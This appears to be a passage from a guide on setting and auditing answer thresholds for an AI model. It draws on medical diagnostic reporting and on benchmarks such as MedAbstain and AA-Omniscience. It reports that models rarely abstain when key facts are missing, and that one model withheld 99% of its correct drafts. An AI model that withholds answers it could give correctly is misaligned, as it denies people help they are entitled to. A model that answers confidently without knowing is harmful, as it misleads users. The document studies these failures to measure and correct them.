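Models seldom abstain on medical questions, even when a doctor would. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) presents MedAbstain, a benchmark built from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half from US medical licensing exams and half from a commercial study service. Each question has four versions: the original and one with a key fact removed, each with and without an added option to abstain. GPT-4.1 mini chose which fact to remove.

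The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how many answer options it took to include the correct one 90% of the time. Adding the option to abstain raised this number more than removing the key fact did, and both changes together raised it most. They conclude that an explicit option to abstain makes models more cautious. But part of the increase may occur simply because the model spreads its probability over one more option.

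Larger models did not consistently abstain better, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped much. Turning on Qwen models' "thinking" mode slightly reduced abstention. The prompts told models that one option was correct and asked for their best effort, which probably also discouraged abstention.

In a small sample from the Qwen models, human reviewers considered abstention appropriate for 38 of 49 questions that lacked a key fact. The models abstained on seven of the 49, and the reviewers agreed with five of those abstentions. In the terms of the patient table, sensitivity was only 13% (5 of 38). The positive predictive value was 71% (5 of 7), which is no better than chance, since abstaining on seven of the questions at random would also have been appropriate about five times. Seven abstentions are too few to show whether the models were choosing the right questions.

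These questions lacked facts, which an answer threshold isn't meant to handle. Mohamadi and colleagues' results are more relevant to complete medical questions. The 11 frontier models they tested rarely abstained on the licensing exam questions either, even under heavy penalties.

### Test by changing the threshold

An operator can test any of these methods by running the same questions at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, coverage should fall or stay the same, and a smaller share of the sent answers should be wrong if the confidence score ranks answers well. The table illustrates this pattern with the airline's 400 checked drafts, comparing an assistant that follows the threshold with one that always sends the drafts in the two highest score groups. The table's scores are averages per question, calculated with the penalty that matches each threshold.

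| Stated threshold | Coverage if followed | Errors among answers | Score if followed | Score if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 23% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 25% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0% | – | 0 | −1.00 |

The two assistants are identical at 0.70 and hard to tell apart at 0.80, so a test at a single threshold could miss the problem. The difference is obvious at 0.95, where the assistant that ignores the threshold loses one point per question.

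Moon adds a check on individual questions. If a model declines a question at 0.70, it should not answer the same question at 0.90, because its chance of being right hasn't changed. In one of Moon's models, up to 40% of the questions failed this check. Replies from a commercial assistant vary at random, so its operator should also run the questions twice at each threshold to see how many decisions change by chance.

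Wu and colleagues state two conditions that a model should meet. Among the questions it answers, the share it gets right should be at least *t*; otherwise, it answers too often. Among those it declines, the share it would have got right should be below *t*, or it abstains too often. Checking the second condition requires the model's best guess for each declined question, as in Zong and colleagues' experiment. The operator can collect these guesses in a test without showing them to users.

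An assistant can meet both conditions and still abstain too often. Llama 3 8B withheld 99% of its correct drafts under the "I don't know" prompt, yet it passes the second condition at a threshold of 0.70 because most of its drafts were wrong, which hid the few reliable ones. The operator should therefore grade the withheld drafts with the highest confidence scores separately. If 95% of them are right and the threshold is 0.80, the assistant is withholding answers it should have given.

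Like the confidence score, this test is valid only for the prompt it was run with. Moon trained one model to decide whether to answer at a given threshold, and the model stopped abstaining when the prompt had one extra line.

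## Report abstentions and recheck the threshold

An operator who leaves abstentions out of the results can make a poor assistant look accurate. Medical researchers have often left indeterminate results out of published test results, and a study of scans for bladder cancer shows how much this can inflate a test's reported accuracy.

### Results missing from the table

Shinkins and colleagues use results from CT urography, an X-ray scan of the kidneys and bladder, for 747 patients at a hospital clinic for people with blood in their urine. Some scans were neither positive nor negative, so the table of results needs a third row for them.

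| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 | 131 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 | 111 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 | 505 |

Without the 111 inconclusive scans (15%), the positive predictive value is 130 of 131, or 99%. But missing a cancer is dangerous, so doctors would still send patients with inconclusive scans for a rigid cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder through a metal tube, just as they would after a positive scan. Of the 242 patients who would have the examination, 140 have cancer, so the positive predictive value falls to 58%.

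The next table compares four ways of counting the inconclusive scans. The first two rows come from Shinkins and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from the same patients.

| Inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% | 58% | 98% |
| Counted as negative | 88% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
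| Counted as errors | 88% | 83% | 56% | 97% |

Researchers who leave out inconclusive results can add a statistic that accounts for them. Test yield is the share of results that are definite, here 636 of 747, or 85%. Effectiveness is the number of correct definite results divided by all results, here 627 of 747, or 84%. Without the inconclusive scans, the same 627 correct results give an accuracy of 99%. Shinkins and colleagues warn that readers may skip these unfamiliar statistics and look only at sensitivity and specificity. They recommend analysing a test the way doctors would use it.

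The third row also shows that only 9% of patients with an inconclusive scan had cancer, compared with 20% of the whole group. An inconclusive result therefore lowered a patient's chance of cancer without ruling it out.

Under STARD, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, which explains the 2015 version, also encourages them to report how often these results occurred and why. As many as 40% of results can be indeterminate. Researchers can count every indeterminate result as an error, as in the last row above and in a study of appendicitis in children.

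Many researchers did not follow the earlier version of the guideline. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% of the studies reported such results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, which may be partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently. The reviews date from 2005 to 2011, so current practice may be better.

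### A report for an AI assistant

The equivalent table for an assistant needs only two rows, sent and withheld, because the gate has one boundary. The columns are correct and wrong drafts. To fill in the withheld row, the operator has to grade drafts that no user saw.

Suppose the airline marks the drafts for 1,000 random questions from one month (the figures are invented).

| Kind of question | Sent, correct | Sent, wrong | Withheld, correct | Withheld, wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
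|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 384 | 16 | 40 | 60 | 80% | 4% |
| Baggage | 317 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 85% | 7% |
| Compensation | 35 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 42% |
| All | 736 | 64 | 80 | 120 | 80% | 8% |

Coverage corresponds to test yield. The airline could truthfully advertise that 92% of the assistant's answers are correct, but only 736 of the 1,000 passengers got a correct answer, so the assistant's effectiveness is 74%. The gate also withheld 80 of the 816 correct drafts, or about 10%.

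Following the bladder example, the airline should also count what happened to the 200 withheld questions. Suppose employees answered 160 of them and were right 95% of the time, the assistant declined 20, and 20 passengers gave up waiting. Employees then added 152 correct answers, so 888 of the 1,000 passengers (89%) got a correct answer from the assistant or an employee. The 89% is the best measure of the whole service, and the 74% shows how much of the work the assistant does.

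The breakdown by kind of question shows a problem with compensation questions that is not visible in the totals. They make up a tenth of the questions but account for 25 of the 64 wrong answers. Only 58% of the compensation answers that the assistant sent were right, well below the airline's answer threshold of 0.80.

Failed lookups belong in a separate list with their causes, because they aren't evidence about the threshold. The bladder researchers did the same with five scans that failed for technical reasons, after finding that the failures were unrelated to cancer.

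### How a hallucination rate can mislead

Published figures for language models can be hard to interpret because they use different denominators. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, has a "hallucination rate" that is easy to mistake for an error rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

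The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. On the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 79% correct and a net score of 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%, nearly five times the share of questions it got wrong.

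The next table compares this result with three invented ones. Selective risk here leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| The same model with more knowledge | 83% | 12% | 5% | 71% | 13% | 71 |
| A weak model that rarely answers | 5% | 8% | 87% | 8% | 62% | −3 |
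| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | – | 0 |

In the second row, the model has learned the answers to 4% of the questions and makes no new errors, but its hallucination rate rises by 13 points. This could lower its overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's main index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. The improved model would gain 0.4 points on the index for accuracy and lose 0.7 for hallucination.

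The model in the third row has a low hallucination rate, but most of the answers it gives are wrong. So a low rate doesn't prove that a model is reliable. On the current page, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but the small model LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8%.

The net score implies an answer threshold of 50%, because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds. The prompt doesn't mention this threshold and only tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

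An operator with a different threshold can recalculate the score. The airline's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, which gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 − 4 × 12 = 31. Another model that answered every question and got 85% right would have a higher net score than Claude, 70 to 67. But with the airline's penalty it would score 85 − 4 × 15 = 25, so the airline should prefer Claude.

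When the benchmark appeared in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. That would lower the implied threshold to 33%, which is too low for most of the uses described here.

Two tests can also give the same model very different hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI published 4.2% from its own test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed its figure to 2% and soon changed it back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of test questions. Without that number, readers can't tell whether chance could explain a difference between 4.2% and 2%.

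Overall scores also hide differences between subjects. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Such comparisons need many questions. Jackson and colleagues published a tenth of their 6,000 questions and found that this subset reproduced the overall scores well, but they warn against using it for single subjects because it has only about 14 questions on each of the 42 topics.

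### When to recheck

A threshold that worked for one model may not work for the next. Medical laboratories have the same problem when they change tests. Vojnov and colleagues warn that the cut-offs for infant HIV tests can't be applied directly from one assay to another. The WHO's boundary of 33 cycles was set for one Roche test. Another test may need more or fewer cycles to detect the same amount of virus, so a laboratory that changes tests has to find the equivalent number. The type of sample may matter too, because whole blood and dried blood spots include genetic material from inside cells and can show more virus than plasma.

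A new language model is like a new assay, and a new prompt is like a new type of sample. The airline can keep its threshold of 0.80 on the true chance of being correct, but it has to find the raw-score cut-off that now matches that threshold, which was previously 0.95.

Model updates can change behaviour a great deal. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points. The newer model must therefore have abstained or given partly correct answers much more often. An update can also make answers less complete. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts on one test of questions about software. If the operator counts an answer as correct whenever every statement in it is true, these omissions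 will not appear in the selective risk.

The same model can perform differently when another company runs it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares 103 hosted versions of open models with copies that Artificial Analysis runs itself. Twenty-four of the hosted versions scored significantly lower. Hosting companies may limit the length of replies, introduce bugs, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money.

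The following schedule is an inference from these cases and from the earlier sections.

| Event | What may have changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or hosting company | Accuracy and the meaning of the raw score | Rerun a fixed set of questions, then recalibrate on about 100 marked drafts per score |
| New prompt, tool or scoring method | The same | The same, before release |
| New users or a new kind of question | How common errors are, and perhaps how well the score ranks drafts | Mark about 100 new drafts, then correct the odds or recalibrate |
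| New fare rules | Which answers are correct | Update the sources and the marked answers |
| New costs or staffing | The break-even point | Recalculate the threshold |
| No known change | Anything the operator has not noticed | Audit a random sample every month |

The fixed set helps only if the questions and the marking stay the same. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51% in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59% in November. But in October, Artificial Analysis had replaced part of the question set and removed questions that had become too easy, so the higher rate isn't evidence that the newer model guesses more. The operator should run the old and new models on the same questions and mark both sets of answers the same way.

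Running each question several times makes it easier to tell a real change from chance. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, so even it occasionally gets an easy question wrong. When Artificial Analysis increased the number of runs per question on long documents from 10 to 25 for its comparison of hosting companies, the average margin of error fell from 4.7 to 2.6 percentage points.

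### Audit the answers that were sent

The airline's employees see the drafts that the assistant escalates, but nobody routinely checks the answers it sends, so errors above the threshold can continue for months. Complaints reveal only some of them. A passenger wrongly told that a ticket is refundable will complain when the refund doesn't arrive, but one wrongly told that it isn't may never find out.

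Breast screening programmes face a similar problem with women who are given the all-clear, and the Swedish trial dealt with it by counting the cancers doctors found later. The airline can sometimes do the same. If the assistant said a ticket was refundable and the refund system later rejected the claim, the operator can find the conflict automatically. For other answers, an employee has to check a random sample, preferably by looking up the correct answer before reading the assistant's.

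Suppose the airline expects 8% of sent answers to be wrong and checks 200 of them each month. It would find 16 errors on average, but the number would vary by chance. The airline decides in advance to investigate if it finds 24 or more.

| True error rate among sent answers | Chance of finding 24 or more errors in 200 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 3% |
| 12% | 53% |
| 16% | 95% |

With this rule, the airline would get a false alarm about once every three years, and would almost always notice within a month if the error rate doubled. The airline would take about two months on average to detect a rise to 12%. At five minutes per answer, the audit takes about 17 hours a month.

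A random sample of 200 would contain only about 15 answers about compensation, too few to measure their error rate. The airline should check extra answers on rare or costly subjects and report those results separately. It should also check extra answers with scores just above the threshold, because these can cause a loss even when the average error rate is low.

### What should prompt a change

A bad audit is a reason to investigate, but not always to raise the threshold. If most of the errors come from one outdated baggage document, the airline should replace the document. A stricter threshold would withhold correct answers on other subjects and might still let the baggage errors through. If most of the errors involve one kind of question, the assistant can escalate those questions until the airline has recalibrated the scores for them.

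The airline should move the boundary if drafts scoring just above it are correct less often than the break-even point of 80%, or if drafts just below it are correct more often than that. Suppose it checks 200 sent answers with scores just above the boundary and finds that 140 (70%) are correct. The true share is probably between 63% and 76%, so the boundary is too low. If 180 of 200 withheld drafts just below the boundary are correct, the true share is probably between 85% and 94%, so the boundary is too high. A result of 78% in either group would not justify a change, since the true share could be on either side of 80%.

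Lowering the threshold requires more caution than raising it, because a wrong answer costs the airline five times as much as escalating. After one unusually good audit, the airline should test the lower threshold on new drafts before using it. A harmful error may need a response before the next audit. If the assistant tells a passenger to travel without a document that the destination requires, the airline should immediately stop it from answering such questions, then look for the cause.
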